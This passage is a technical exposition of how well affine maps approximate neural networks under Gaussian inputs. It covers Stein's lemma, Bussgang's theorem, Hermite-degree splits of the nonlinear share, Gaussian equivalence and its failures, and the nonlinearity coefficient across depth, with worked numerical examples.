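Let $z$ be a standard normal variable with density $\varphi(z)=e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and let $g$ be a differentiable function whose derivative has a finite average size. Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, states that

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)]=\mathbb{E}[g'(z)].$$

The proof uses one special property of the bell curve, $\varphi'(z)=-z\varphi(z)$. Substituting it and integrating by parts gives

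$$\int g(z)\,z\,\varphi(z)\,dz=-\int g(z)\,\varphi'(z)\,dz=\int g'(z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz.$$

The boundary terms vanish because $g(z)\varphi(z)$ goes to zero at both ends.

Since $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the left side of the lemma is the least-squares slope. The slope of the least-squares line therefore equals the average slope of $g$. For a Gaussian input $x$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the lemma becomes $\mathbb{E}[(x-m)g(x)]=s^2\,\mathbb{E}[g'(x)]$, and dividing by $s^2$ shows that the least-squares slope is again the average slope, $\mathbb{E}[g'(x)]$.

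This makes the slopes from the previous section easy to check. ReLU has derivative 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, so its slope is 0.5. The derivative of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, which averages 3.

Stein's lemma still holds for ReLU, despite its corner, because the input lands exactly on the corner with probability zero. The lemma fails for a function with a jump if we average only the ordinary derivative. For example, the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, has derivative zero everywhere except at the jump, but its best slope is $\mathbb{E}|z|\approx0.798$. We can correct for this by adding the jump's height times the input's density there, $2\times0.399$.

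### The fitted matrix is the average Jacobian

With many inputs, the derivative becomes the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. Any Gaussian vector can be written as $x=m+Lz$, where the coordinates of $z$ are independent standard normals and $LL^T=\Sigma$. Applying the lemma to one coordinate of $z$ at a time, with the others held fixed, gives $\mathbb{E}[f(x)z^T]=\mathbb{E}[J(x)]\,L$. Then

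$$C=\mathbb{E}[f(x)(x-m)^T]=\mathbb{E}[f(x)z^T]\,L^T=\mathbb{E}[J(x)]\,\Sigma,$$

and so

$$A=C\Sigma^{-1}=\mathbb{E}[J(x)].$$

The Jacobian at one input describes the network only near that input, but its average over a Gaussian input distribution is the linear part of the best affine approximation to the network over that distribution.

The Gaussian is the only distribution for which the best slope equals the average derivative for every smooth function. For example, if the inputs to $x^3$ are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, the best slope is $\tfrac15\div\tfrac13=0.6$, but the average derivative is 1.

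### Bussgang's theorem

Signal engineers had an equivalent result two decades before Stein's work. Bussgang (1952), in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*, studied random signals passing through devices such as clippers, which cut off peaks. Let $x$ and $y$ be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, for example samples of two related radio signals, and let $U$ be the distortion applied to $x$. Then

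$$\mathbb{E}[U(x)\,y]=B\,\mathbb{E}[xy],\qquad B=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,U(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}.$$

The distortion only multiplies the correlation between the signals by a constant, however severe the clipping. Bussgang proposed using this to build a simpler correlator. If an engineer deliberately clips one signal to two levels, the correlator can use that signal to gate the other instead of multiplying the two continuously.

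We can prove the theorem by writing $y$ as a multiple of $x$ plus an error $\varepsilon$ that is uncorrelated with $x$. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so $\varepsilon$ is independent of $U(x)$ and adds nothing to the average, leaving only the multiple of $x$.

The constant $B$, now called the Bussgang gain, is the least-squares slope. Bussgang's value for the "linear rectifier", the device that computes ReLU, is 0.5. He also defined a normalised gain, whose square is the linear share when the input has mean zero. For the rectifier, the normalised gain is 0.707, so the linear share is $0.707^2=0.5$. He described the normalised gain as the correlation coefficient between input and output, but this is correct only when the output has mean zero. ReLU's output has a positive mean, and its squared correlation with the input is $R^2=0.733$.

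Setting $y=x$ leads to the form that engineers use today:

$$U(x)=Bx+\eta,$$

a gain times the input plus a distortion $\eta$ that is uncorrelated with it. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, point out that this decomposition follows from Bussgang's results but does not appear in his report. In their version for vectors, $B$ becomes the matrix $C\Sigma^{-1}$. The distortion $\eta$ contains the constant and nonlinear components together. When the output averages zero, the engineers' signal-to-distortion ratio is LAR/NAR. For the sign function it is $0.637/0.363\approx1.75$.

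### Uncorrelated distortion is not independent noise

Like the remainder in the previous section, the distortion $\eta$ is uncorrelated with the input but not independent of it. For example, with the sign function, an input of 2 always gives $\eta=1-1.596=-0.596$.

Engineers often treat $\eta$ as independent Gaussian noise anyway, and Demir and Björnson explain when this is safe. When the transmitted signal is Gaussian, no uncorrelated disturbance of the same power lowers the achievable data rate more than independent Gaussian noise does. The real system can therefore achieve the data rate calculated under this assumption, and a receiver that exploits the information in $\eta$ may do better.

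The assumption is riskier when several distortions occur at once. Demir and Björnson simulated a receiver with four antennas, each of which received a different mixture of the same transmitted signals and rounded it to a few bits. Most of the distortions were correlated across antennas when the rounding was coarse, some strongly, but the correlations almost disappeared when it was fine. They warn that researchers commonly neglect these correlations without giving a reason, and that this can cause substantial errors. The hidden units of a network are similar to these antennas, because they all receive mixtures of the same inputs.

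### The affine fit of a one-hidden-layer network

Belrose and Rigg used Stein's lemma to find the affine fit of the network

$$f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

for Gaussian inputs with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They begin with the pre-activations $y=W_1x+b_1$, the numbers that enter the activation function. An affine map of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so $y$ has mean $W_1m+b_1$ and covariance $W_1\Sigma W_1^T$. Each hidden unit $i$ therefore receives a Gaussian number, whose mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ come straight from the weights.

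The fit needs two averages for each unit, its mean activation and its mean derivative. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative probability, and leaving out the index $i$, ReLU gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)]=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y)]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right).$$

The mean derivative is the probability that the unit is active. For GELU, let $t=\mu/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. After simplification, the formulas are

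$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)]=\mu\,\Phi(t)+\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\,\varphi(t),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y)]=\Phi(t)+\frac{t\,\varphi(t)}{1+s^2}.$$

For activation functions without such formulas, Belrose and Rigg recommend numerical integration, which is fast and accurate in one dimension.

The remaining step is to combine the units. Stein's lemma gives the covariance of each activation with each input:

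$$\mathrm{Cov}[\sigma(y_i),x_j]=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y_i)]\,\mathrm{Cov}[y_i,x_j].$$

Belrose and Rigg print this equation with $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y_i)x_j]$ on the left, which is correct only for inputs with mean zero. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of mean derivatives. The covariance of all the activations with all the inputs is then $DW_1\Sigma$. Multiplying by $W_2$ and by $\Sigma^{-1}$ cancels the input covariance and leaves

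$$A=W_2DW_1,\qquad b=W_2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)]+b_2-Am.$$

Deleting the activation function would give the matrix $W_2W_1$. The least-squares matrix $A = W_2DW_1$ differs only by the factor $D$, which gives each hidden unit its own gain. A ReLU unit that is active on 10 percent of inputs has a gain of 0.1, and one that is always active has a gain of 1. The input distribution affects $A$ because it determines how often each unit is active.

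For a feed-forward block the size of those in the smallest GPT-2, the calculation takes two scalar formulas for each of 3,072 hidden units and one matrix product. Finding the shares takes more work, because the total output variance depends on the covariance of every pair of activations. Bussgang gives a closed form for two ReLU units whose pre-activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$:

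$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y_1)\sigma(y_2)]=\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}+r\left(\frac{\pi}{2}+\arcsin r\right)}{2\pi}.$$

With nonzero means there is no such simple formula, and sampling Gaussian inputs is often the easier way to estimate the output variance.

### A network with two hidden units

Take two independent standard normal inputs and two ReLU units with pre-activations

$$y_1=0.6x_1+0.8x_2+1,\qquad y_2=0.8x_1-0.6x_2,$$

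and let the output be $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$. Both pre-activations have variance 1. Their covariance is $0.48-0.48=0$, so they are independent and the variances of the two units' contributions simply add.

| Hidden unit | Mean of $y$ | Mean activation | Mean derivative | Activation variance | Linear part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 0.751 | 0.708 | 0.043 |
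| 2 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.091 |

The fitted coefficients are

$$0.841\,(0.6,\ 0.8)-2\times0.5\,(0.8,\ -0.6)=(-0.295,\ 1.273).$$

The mean output is $1.083-2\times0.399=0.285$, which is also the intercept because the inputs average zero. The best affine map is therefore $-0.295x_1+1.273x_2+0.285$.

Unit 2 has an output weight of −2, so its variances are multiplied by four. The linear variance is $0.708+4\times0.250=1.708$ and the nonlinear variance is $0.043+4\times0.091=0.407$. Adding the squared mean, 0.081, gives an average squared size of 2.196. Dividing each part by this total gives CAR = 0.037, LAR = 0.778 and NAR = 0.185. The linear share of the variance is $R^2=0.808$.

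Deleting the activation function would give the map $-x_1+2x_2+1$. Its average squared error is 1.942, nearly five times that of the fitted map, and it would score 0.08, compared with 0.81 for the fitted map. It treats both units as always active, although unit 2 is inactive half the time.

### Gated blocks

Each hidden unit of a gated block computes $\sigma(y)\,z$, where $y=w^Tx+b$ and $z=v^Tx+c$ are jointly Gaussian. By the product rule, its average derivative with respect to the inputs is

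$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y)\,z]\;w^T+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)]\;v^T.$$

Belrose and Rigg get to the fit through a more general theorem about averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(X)Y_1\cdots Y_n]$, where all the variables are jointly Gaussian. They write each $Y_i$ as $\alpha_i+\beta_iX+\varepsilon_i$, its best line in $X$ plus an error independent of $X$, and multiply out. Only one-dimensional averages of $g(X)$ times powers of $X$ remain. With two factors,

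$$\mathbb{E}[gY_1Y_2]=\beta_1\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[gX^2]+(\alpha_1\beta_2+\alpha_2\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}[gX]+\big(\alpha_1\alpha_2+\mathrm{Cov}[\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2]\big)\,\mathbb{E}[g].$$

The paper gives the last coefficient as a product, $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2]$, but it must be a sum. When $g=1$ and all means are zero, the formula should return the covariance of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and the printed version omits the part of this covariance that is not due to $X$.

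Gating can remove much of the linear component. Suppose the pre-activations $y$ and $z$ are independent standard normals. The best affine fit to $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\,z$ is $0.399z$, with $R^2=0.318$, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary ReLU unit. Without an activation function, the unit computes $yz$, and its average derivative is $\mathbb{E}[z]\,w^T+\mathbb{E}[y]\,v^T$, so it has no linear component when both pre-activations have mean zero.

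### Mixtures of Gaussians

A single Gaussian describes data that falls into groups poorly, so Belrose and Rigg extend the method to Gaussian mixtures, in which each input comes from one of several Gaussians. For MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, they use one Gaussian per digit. They note that people have difficulty telling this mixture's samples apart from real MNIST images.

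Suppose component $k$ has probability $\pi_k$, mean $m_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and that within it the function has mean $\bar f_k$ and fitted matrix $A_k$. The overall covariance of outputs with inputs is the average covariance within the components plus the covariance between their means:

$$C=\sum_k\pi_k\,A_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k\pi_k\,(\bar f_k-\bar f)(m_k-m)^T.$$

The same rule gives the input covariance $\Sigma$, and $A=C\Sigma^{-1}$ as before. Every term has a closed form, but the fitted matrix is no longer the average Jacobian. For example, let $f(x)=x^3$ and let the inputs come equally from two Gaussians with variance 1 and means −2 and 2. The average derivative is 15 in each component, so it is also 15 overall. Because each component has variance 1, the covariance between input and output within it is also 15. The mean outputs of the components are −14 and 14, so the differences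 between components add $14\times2=28$, for a total covariance of 43. The input variance is 5, so the least-squares slope is $43/5=8.6$.

When no small Gaussian mixture describes the inputs well, as may be the case inside a transformer, a fit to recorded samples is needed instead. Belrose and Rigg suggest starting this fit from the Gaussian solution.

### Splitting the nonlinear share by degree

For Gaussian inputs we can also split the nonlinear component into quadratic, cubic and higher parts. Ordinary powers of $x$ are not suitable for this because they overlap. For example, $x^3$ has a linear component of $3x$. Hermite polynomials are powers of $x$ with the overlap removed. For a standard normal input, and scaled to have an average square of one, the first four are

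$$h_0=1,\quad h_1=x,\quad h_2=\frac{x^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{x^3-3x}{\sqrt6}.$$

Any two of them are orthogonal. Every function with a finite average square is a sum $\sum_n c_nh_n(x)$ with $c_n=\mathbb{E}[f(x)h_n(x)]$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]=c_0^2+c_1^2+c_2^2+c_3^2+\cdots$$

Dividing each term by the total gives CAR from the first term, LAR from the second, and NAR from the sum of the rest. Applying Stein's lemma $n$ times gives $c_n=\mathbb{E}[f^{(n)}(x)]/\sqrt{n!}$. The linear coefficient is therefore the average slope, and the quadratic coefficient is the average second derivative divided by $\sqrt2$.

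| Function | Constant | Linear | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| GELU | 0.187 | 0.588 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.637 | 0 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| Sign | 0 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.257 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

About 88 percent of ReLU's nonlinear share is quadratic, and adding the degree-2 term to the best-fitting line raises the explained variance from 73 to 97 percent. GELU is smoother, so about 94 percent of its nonlinear share is quadratic and very little lies above degree 4. The sign function has a jump, so a quarter of its average square is at degree 5 or above.

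With several independent standard normal inputs, the building blocks are products of these polynomials, grouped by total degree. For example, $x_1x_2$ has degree 2. If the inputs are correlated, a linear change of coordinates makes them independent without changing the degree of any term.

### The cost of a quadratic fit

A quadratic function of $x$ is an affine function of a longer list that contains the inputs and all their products $x_ix_j$, so least squares works on that list without modification. However, the list can be very long. An MNIST image has $28\times28=784$ pixels, which give $784\times785/2=307{,}720$ distinct products, or 308,504 features with the pixels themselves. Belrose and Rigg calculate that the covariance matrix of the products has about 95 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would take up about 379 gigabytes, more than an H100 graphics card can hold.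 The time needed to solve the equations grows as the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs multiplies it by 64.

Standard normal inputs avoid the problem because the products are then uncorrelated, which makes the huge matrix diagonal. Each coefficient is one covariance divided by the product's variance, which is 2 for squares such as $x_1^2$ and 1 for mixed products such as $x_1x_2$. Belrose and Rigg calculated the coefficients under this assumption and then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the MNIST mixture. Since the squared error has no false minima, they expect the result to be very close to the true best fit, although random sampling leaves visible noise in their measurements.

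The obstacle is the mixture and not the correlation between pixels. A change of coordinates turns any single Gaussian with an invertible covariance into a standard one, and a quadratic function stays quadratic. For a one-hidden-layer network with standard normal inputs, the coefficients come from the average matrix of second derivatives, which for a single output is

$$\sum_k a_k\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma''(y_k)]\,w_kw_k^T,$$

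where $w_k$ holds the input weights of hidden unit $k$ and $a_k$ is its output weight. For ReLU, the average second derivative is the probability density of $y_k$ at zero, where the corner is.

On the mixture imitating MNIST, quadratic fits explained over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs of a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the highest feasible for modern-sized networks, because the number of coefficients to store grows as the number of inputs raised to the power of the degree. They write that their method can do little on its own if the quadratic fit is poor.

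### Replacing the remainder by noise

Hermite polynomials also explain why Hu and Lu, whose theorem appears in the previous section, could replace the nonlinear component of random hidden units by independent noise. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the weight vectors of two hidden units, both of length 1, and let the inputs be standard normal. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[h_n(w^Tx)\,h_n(w'^Tx)]=(w^Tw')^n.$$

With 784 inputs, two random weight vectors typically have an overlap $w^Tw'$ of about $1/\sqrt{784}\approx0.036$. The linear parts of the two units then have a correlation of 0.036, the quadratic parts 0.0013 and the cubic parts 0.00005. The remainders are almost uncorrelated because each extra degree multiplies the correlation by the overlap again.

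Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), analysed a layer with random Gaussian weights and data, using activation functions shifted to average zero. They found that the eigenvalues of the layer's output covariance depend on the activation function only through two quantities: the average of its square, and the square of its average slope, scaled by the input's spread. By Stein's lemma, the second quantity divided by the first is $R^2$. In their family of activation functions, this ratio ranges from 0 for the shifted absolute value to 1 for a linear function.

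When the ratio is zero and the layer has as many units as inputs, the outputs have the same distribution of singular values as the original data. The noise picture predicts this, because an activation function with no linear component turns random data into something resembling fresh random data. In simulations with ten layers, the eigenvalue distribution stayed the same through the last layer only when the ratio was zero. Pennington and Worah also trained output weights to memorise random targets, drawing a different activation function for each run. The training errors matched a theory that used only the two constants.

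Researchers call the replacement Gaussian equivalence. According to *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), the idea came from the study of random kernel matrices, and Mei and Montanari proved the equivalence for weights drawn uniformly from a sphere. Goldt and co-authors gave theoretical and numerical evidence for a wider class of models. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) lists later extensions to other loss functions and to random networks with several layers.

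The theorems concern averages over the model's predictions, such as training and test error. Each prediction is a weighted sum over many hidden units, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian if no small group of terms dominates it. The hidden units themselves do not become Gaussian, as *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) notes. For example, a ReLU unit never returns a negative number.

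Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, show that the nonlinear component of the hidden units acts as noise in a trained model, adding a term to the test error equal to the component's variance times the average squared output weight. For ReLU, the ratio of nonlinear to linear variance (NAR/LAR) is $1-2/\pi\approx0.363$. Even when the function to be learned is exactly linear, the model keeps some systematic error, because its hidden units never reproduce the inputs perfectly. Rocks and Mehta call the three components of a hidden unit "statistically independent", although they are only uncorrelated. The formulas nevertheless agreed well with simulations that had between 10 and 1,000 features and examples.

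### Where the replacement fails

The overlaps are small because the weights are random. If training has aligned two units so that their overlap is 0.9, their quadratic parts have a correlation of 0.81. If a hundred units have identical weights, their remainders are also identical, and the sum of those remainders has 10,000 times the variance of one, compared with 100 times if they were independent.

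Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the weights are random. The proofs by Mei and Montanari and by Hu and Lu let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples grow in proportion. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the numbers of hidden units and examples grow as the square of the number of inputs. There are then about as many examples as products $x_ix_j$, so the model can learn from the quadratic parts of its hidden units. Treating those parts as noise unrelated to the target would miss this, so the Gaussian surrogate has to match the covariance of the hidden units with the target as well as with each other.

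Even that surrogate can make wrong predictions. Wen and colleagues compared two targets for a random-feature model with 50 inputs, 1,250 training examples and ReLU units. Both targets mixed quadratic and cubic terms in the same proportions, but one depended on a single direction in input space, while the other spread its terms randomly over all the products of inputs. The Gaussian surrogate makes the same predictions for both targets. These predictions were correct for the spread-out target in every case. For the single-direction target, they were correct when the training and test losses were both squared errors, but wrong when the model trained on hinge loss, a common loss for classification, or when the test counted misclassified examples.

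The cause is the shape of the prediction's distribution. A model that learns the single-direction target gains a term proportional to $(u^Tx)^2-1$, where $u$ is the target's direction. This term's distribution has a long tail on one side. In the spread-out target, many small quadratic terms have a nearly Gaussian sum. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the surrogate matches, but other losses depend on the whole distribution.

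Wen and colleagues fix the surrogate by keeping the actual nonlinear terms along the few directions that matter for the target and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables. They prove that this version gives the correct training and test errors in the large-size limit for a broad class of targets and losses. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and random first-layer weights, but they cite numerical studies in which the plain Gaussian surrogate made accurate predictions for features from trained networks and for real data.

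## What the Jacobian and depth say about the linear share

For Gaussian inputs, the fitted matrix is the average Jacobian, so a constant Jacobian and one that varies widely across inputs can give the same matrix. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* describes a measure, the NLC, that squares the Jacobian before averaging so that the variations cannot cancel. The NLC limits what the linear share can be but is not a substitute for it. Both follow simple rules as a random network gets deeper.

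### The nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp starts from the fact that a straight line has a constant derivative. For a function on an interval, he takes the root-mean-square derivative, multiplies it by the length of the interval and divides by the length of the output range. A straight line scores 1 and any other function scores more. He squares the derivative because the average absolute derivative would give a score of 1 to every function that only rises or only falls, however curved it is.

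For a network $f$ with Jacobian $J(x)$ and input covariance $\Sigma$, the definition becomes

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^T\big)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)]}}.$$

The numerator is the mean squared length of $J(x)\delta$, the output change that the Jacobian predicts for a random input step $\delta$ with mean zero and the same covariance as the inputs. The denominator is the variance of the outputs. The two are equal for an affine map, so its NLC is 1 on any input distribution. In a network with an NLC of 10, the root-mean-square length of the predicted change is ten times the standard deviation of the outputs. A function can reach such a value by reversing direction many times, or by making most of its change in a few steep steps.

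With a standard normal input, ReLU's squared derivative averages 0.5 and its output variance is 0.341. Its NLC² is therefore 1.467 and its NLC is 1.21.

Because $A=\mathbb{E}[J(x)]$ for Gaussian inputs, $R^2$ has almost the same formula:

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma A^T)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)]},\qquad \mathrm{NLC}^2-R^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((J(x)-A)\,\Sigma\,(J(x)-A)^T\big)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)]}.$$

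$R^2$ uses the square of the average Jacobian, while NLC² uses the average of the squared Jacobian. The gap between these two quantities measures how much the Jacobian varies from input to input. Neither $R^2$ nor NLC² depends on the constant component.

### Three theorems from one average

Philipp proves three theorems about the NLC for Gaussian inputs:

- The NLC is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if $f$ is affine.
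- If the linear component of $f$ is zero, the NLC is at least $\sqrt2$.
- If $f$ is not affine and $\tilde f$ is its nonlinear component, then

$$\mathrm{NLC}(f)^2=\frac{\mathrm{LAR}}{\mathrm{LAR}+\mathrm{NAR}}+\frac{\mathrm{NAR}}{\mathrm{LAR}+\mathrm{NAR}}\,\mathrm{NLC}(\tilde f)^2.$$

All three follow from the Hermite expansion in the previous section. The derivative of a Hermite polynomial is a multiple of the one below it, $h_n'=\sqrt n\,h_{n-1}$. If $f=\sum_n c_nh_n$, the mean squared derivative is therefore $\sum_n n\,c_n^2$, while the variance is $\sum_{n\ge1}c_n^2$. Write $p_n$ for the part of the output variance at degree $n$. Then

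$$\mathrm{NLC}^2=\sum_{n\ge1}n\,p_n.$$

NLC² is the average Hermite degree of the non-constant part of the function. The same formula holds for several inputs. In coordinates that make the inputs independent standard normals, the trace in the numerator is the squared size of the Jacobian. Differentiating a product of Hermite polynomials with respect to each coordinate and adding up the squares then gives the total degree as a factor.

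NLC² is a weighted average of degrees that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every term has degree 1. Without a linear component, every degree is at least 2, so NLC² is at least 2. In the weighted average, the degree-1 term contributes $p_1=R^2$. The other terms make up a fraction $1-R^2$ of the variance, and their average degree is the remainder's NLC².

For ReLU, the remainder has a mean squared derivative of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0908, so its NLC² is 2.752. The weighted average is $0.733+0.267\times2.752=1.467$, as before. Degrees 1, 2 and 4 hold 98.6 percent of ReLU's variance and contribute 1.278 of this total. The other 1.4 percent of the variance has an average degree of about 14, because of the corner at zero, and contributes the remaining 0.189. The NLC is therefore much more sensitive than $R^2$ to sharp features that carry little variance.

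The lower limits depend on the Gaussian assumption. Philipp notes that if the inputs form separate clusters and $f$ is constant on each one, the Jacobian is zero at every input and so is the NLC. The NLC can also drop below 1 without clusters. It is 0.91 for $f(x)=\sin(\pi x/2)$ with inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, although the function is visibly curved. Philipp checked how much this matters in practice by replacing real data with Gaussian inputs. In untrained fully connected networks, the NLC stayed almost the same for all but a few designs. In trained ones, the NLC values for real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of around 0.9.

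### What the NLC implies about the linear error

Subtracting 1 from the average degree gives $\mathrm{NLC}^2-1=\sum_{n\ge2}(n-1)\,p_n$. Every factor $n-1$ in this sum is at least 1, and so

$$1-R^2\le\mathrm{NLC}^2-1.$$

For Gaussian inputs, an NLC close to 1 guarantees a good affine fit. If the NLC is 1.05, the fit misses at most 10.3 percent of the output variance. This bound is exact when the nonlinear component is purely quadratic. For ReLU, the bound on the share of variance missed is 0.467, and the true share is 0.267. Once the NLC reaches $\sqrt2$, the bound is 1 or more and gives no information.

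There is no bound in the other direction, so a function can have a large NLC even when a straight line fits it almost perfectly. Consider $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$ with a standard normal input. The sine term adds only 0.005 to the variance, so $R^2$ is 0.995. But the slope of that term ranges from −10 to 10, which raises NLC² to about 51 and the NLC to 7.1.

The thesis describes NLC² as proportional to the squared error of the linear approximation, relative to the function's overall magnitude. This reading is too strong. Rearranging the third theorem gives

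$$1-R^2=\frac{\mathrm{NLC}(f)^2-1}{\mathrm{NLC}(\tilde f)^2-1},$$

so the error also depends on the NLC of the remainder. Mixtures of $x$ with a single Hermite polynomial show how much this matters. A function with an NLC² of 1.5 has an $R^2$ of 0.5 if its nonlinear part has degree 2, 0.95 if it has degree 11, and 0.99 if it has degree 51. Only among functions whose remainders have the same NLC is the error proportional to anything simple, and then it is proportional to $\mathrm{NLC}^2-1$. The error is also relative to the variance, not to the overall magnitude, which includes the constant component.

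### Adding layers to a random network

In a very wide network with random weights, we can calculate both $R^2$ and the NLC at any depth. Take ReLU, subtract its mean of 0.399 and divide by its standard deviation of 0.584, so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1. Now follow two inputs through the network. If a hidden unit's pre-activations for the two inputs have correlation $c$, its outputs have correlation

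$$C(c)=\sum_{n\ge1}p_n\,c^n,$$

because the degree-$n$ parts of the two outputs have correlation $c^n$. A unit in the next layer adds up many of these outputs with random weights. Its pre-activations are again Gaussian, with correlation $C(c)$, so ten layers apply $C$ ten times.

The result is another power series in $c$, and its coefficients are the variance shares of the whole network at each degree. Its slope at $c=0$ is the coefficient of $c$, which is $R^2$. Its slope at $c=1$ is the average degree, which is NLC². Because $C(0)=0$ and $C(1)=1$, the chain rule multiplies the slopes of the layers together:

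$$R^2=0.733^L,\qquad \mathrm{NLC}=1.211^L$$

for $L$ layers. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* proves the two ingredients separately: the slope at 0 gives an activation function's linear share, and the slope at 1 gives the NLC of a wide network.

After ten layers, the best affine map explains only 4.5% of the output variance ($R^2 = 0.045$). The NLC is 6.8, slightly below that of the rippled line, whose $R^2$ is 0.995.

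Subtracting the mean makes a large difference. Ordinary ReLU outputs are never negative, so the outputs for any two inputs share a positive part. Each later layer passes on this shared part and adds to it, until all inputs give nearly the same output. The table compares ReLU with the mean subtracted to ordinary ReLU, whose output is rescaled to keep its average square at 1 but still includes the mean.

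| Layers | Centred: $R^2$ | Centred: NLC | Ordinary: CAR | Ordinary: $R^2$ | Ordinary: NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 1.21 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 1.47 | 0.494 | 0.596 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.212 | 2.61 | 0.736 | 0.396 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 6.79 | 0.872 | 0.262 | 2.79 |

After ten ordinary ReLU layers, the constant share is 0.872, the linear share 0.034 and the nonlinear share 0.095. The linear and nonlinear shares are both small because the function is nearly constant. $R^2$, which ignores the constant component, falls more slowly than in the centred network because a pre-activation that barely changes across inputs seldom changes sign, and a ReLU is linear on each side of zero. In very deep ordinary ReLU networks, $R^2$ falls roughly as $1/L$ and the NLC grows in proportion to $L$, whereas in the centred network both change exponentially with $L$.

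In *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024) studied the whole distribution of degrees for inputs on a sphere, where polynomials called spherical harmonics replace Hermite polynomials. They prove that the slope at 1 of a single layer's correlation function, with the constant part included, determines how the network behaves as depth increases. If the slope is below 1, the network tends to a constant and its derivatives vanish. If it is above 1, as for the activation function tanh, the average squared degree grows exponentially. Ordinary ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, and the network tends to a constant in mean square but its derivatives do not vanish. Di Lillo and colleagues interpret this as a nearly flat function with isolated spikes. In their calculations, only a few degrees accounted for at least 99 percent of a ReLU network's average square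 at any depth. Centring ReLU raises the slope to 1.467, so the average squared degree grows exponentially.

These results assume infinitely wide layers, independent Gaussian weights and no biases. The power-series calculation also assumes many independent inputs with equal variance. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, slows the decay. Suppose each layer outputs an equal mixture of its input and a randomly weighted, centred ReLU branch. The slopes are then averages of the branch's slopes and 1, so each layer multiplies $R^2$ by 0.867. After ten layers, $R^2$ is 0.24 and the NLC is 2.9.

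Philipp found that the infinite-width formula for the NLC was accurate for most of his untrained, finite-width fully connected networks. Changing their width to 50 or 500 made almost no difference. The main exceptions used activation functions based on $x^2$, which amplify small differences in the lengths of the activation vectors from layer to layer. After training, the formula usually overestimated the NLC, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that the linear share still follows it.

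### What the initial NLC predicted about test error

Philipp's main claim for the NLC was that its value before training could help designers reject bad architectures without training them. He tested this on 750 fully connected networks, 250 for each of three datasets: CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), MNIST, and waveform-noise (40 input features and three classes). He chose each network's depth, activation function, initial weight scale, normalisation and skip connections at random, adjusted its width to give it about a million parameters, and trained it 40 times with different starting learning rates.

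Philipp then trained 552 convolutional networks on the CIFAR10 image dataset, with 20 starting learning rates each. Many of their activation functions blended a standard function with a straight line, so some of the networks were nearly linear. The protocol was weaker for this group because there was no validation set and he had to choose the learning rate by test error.

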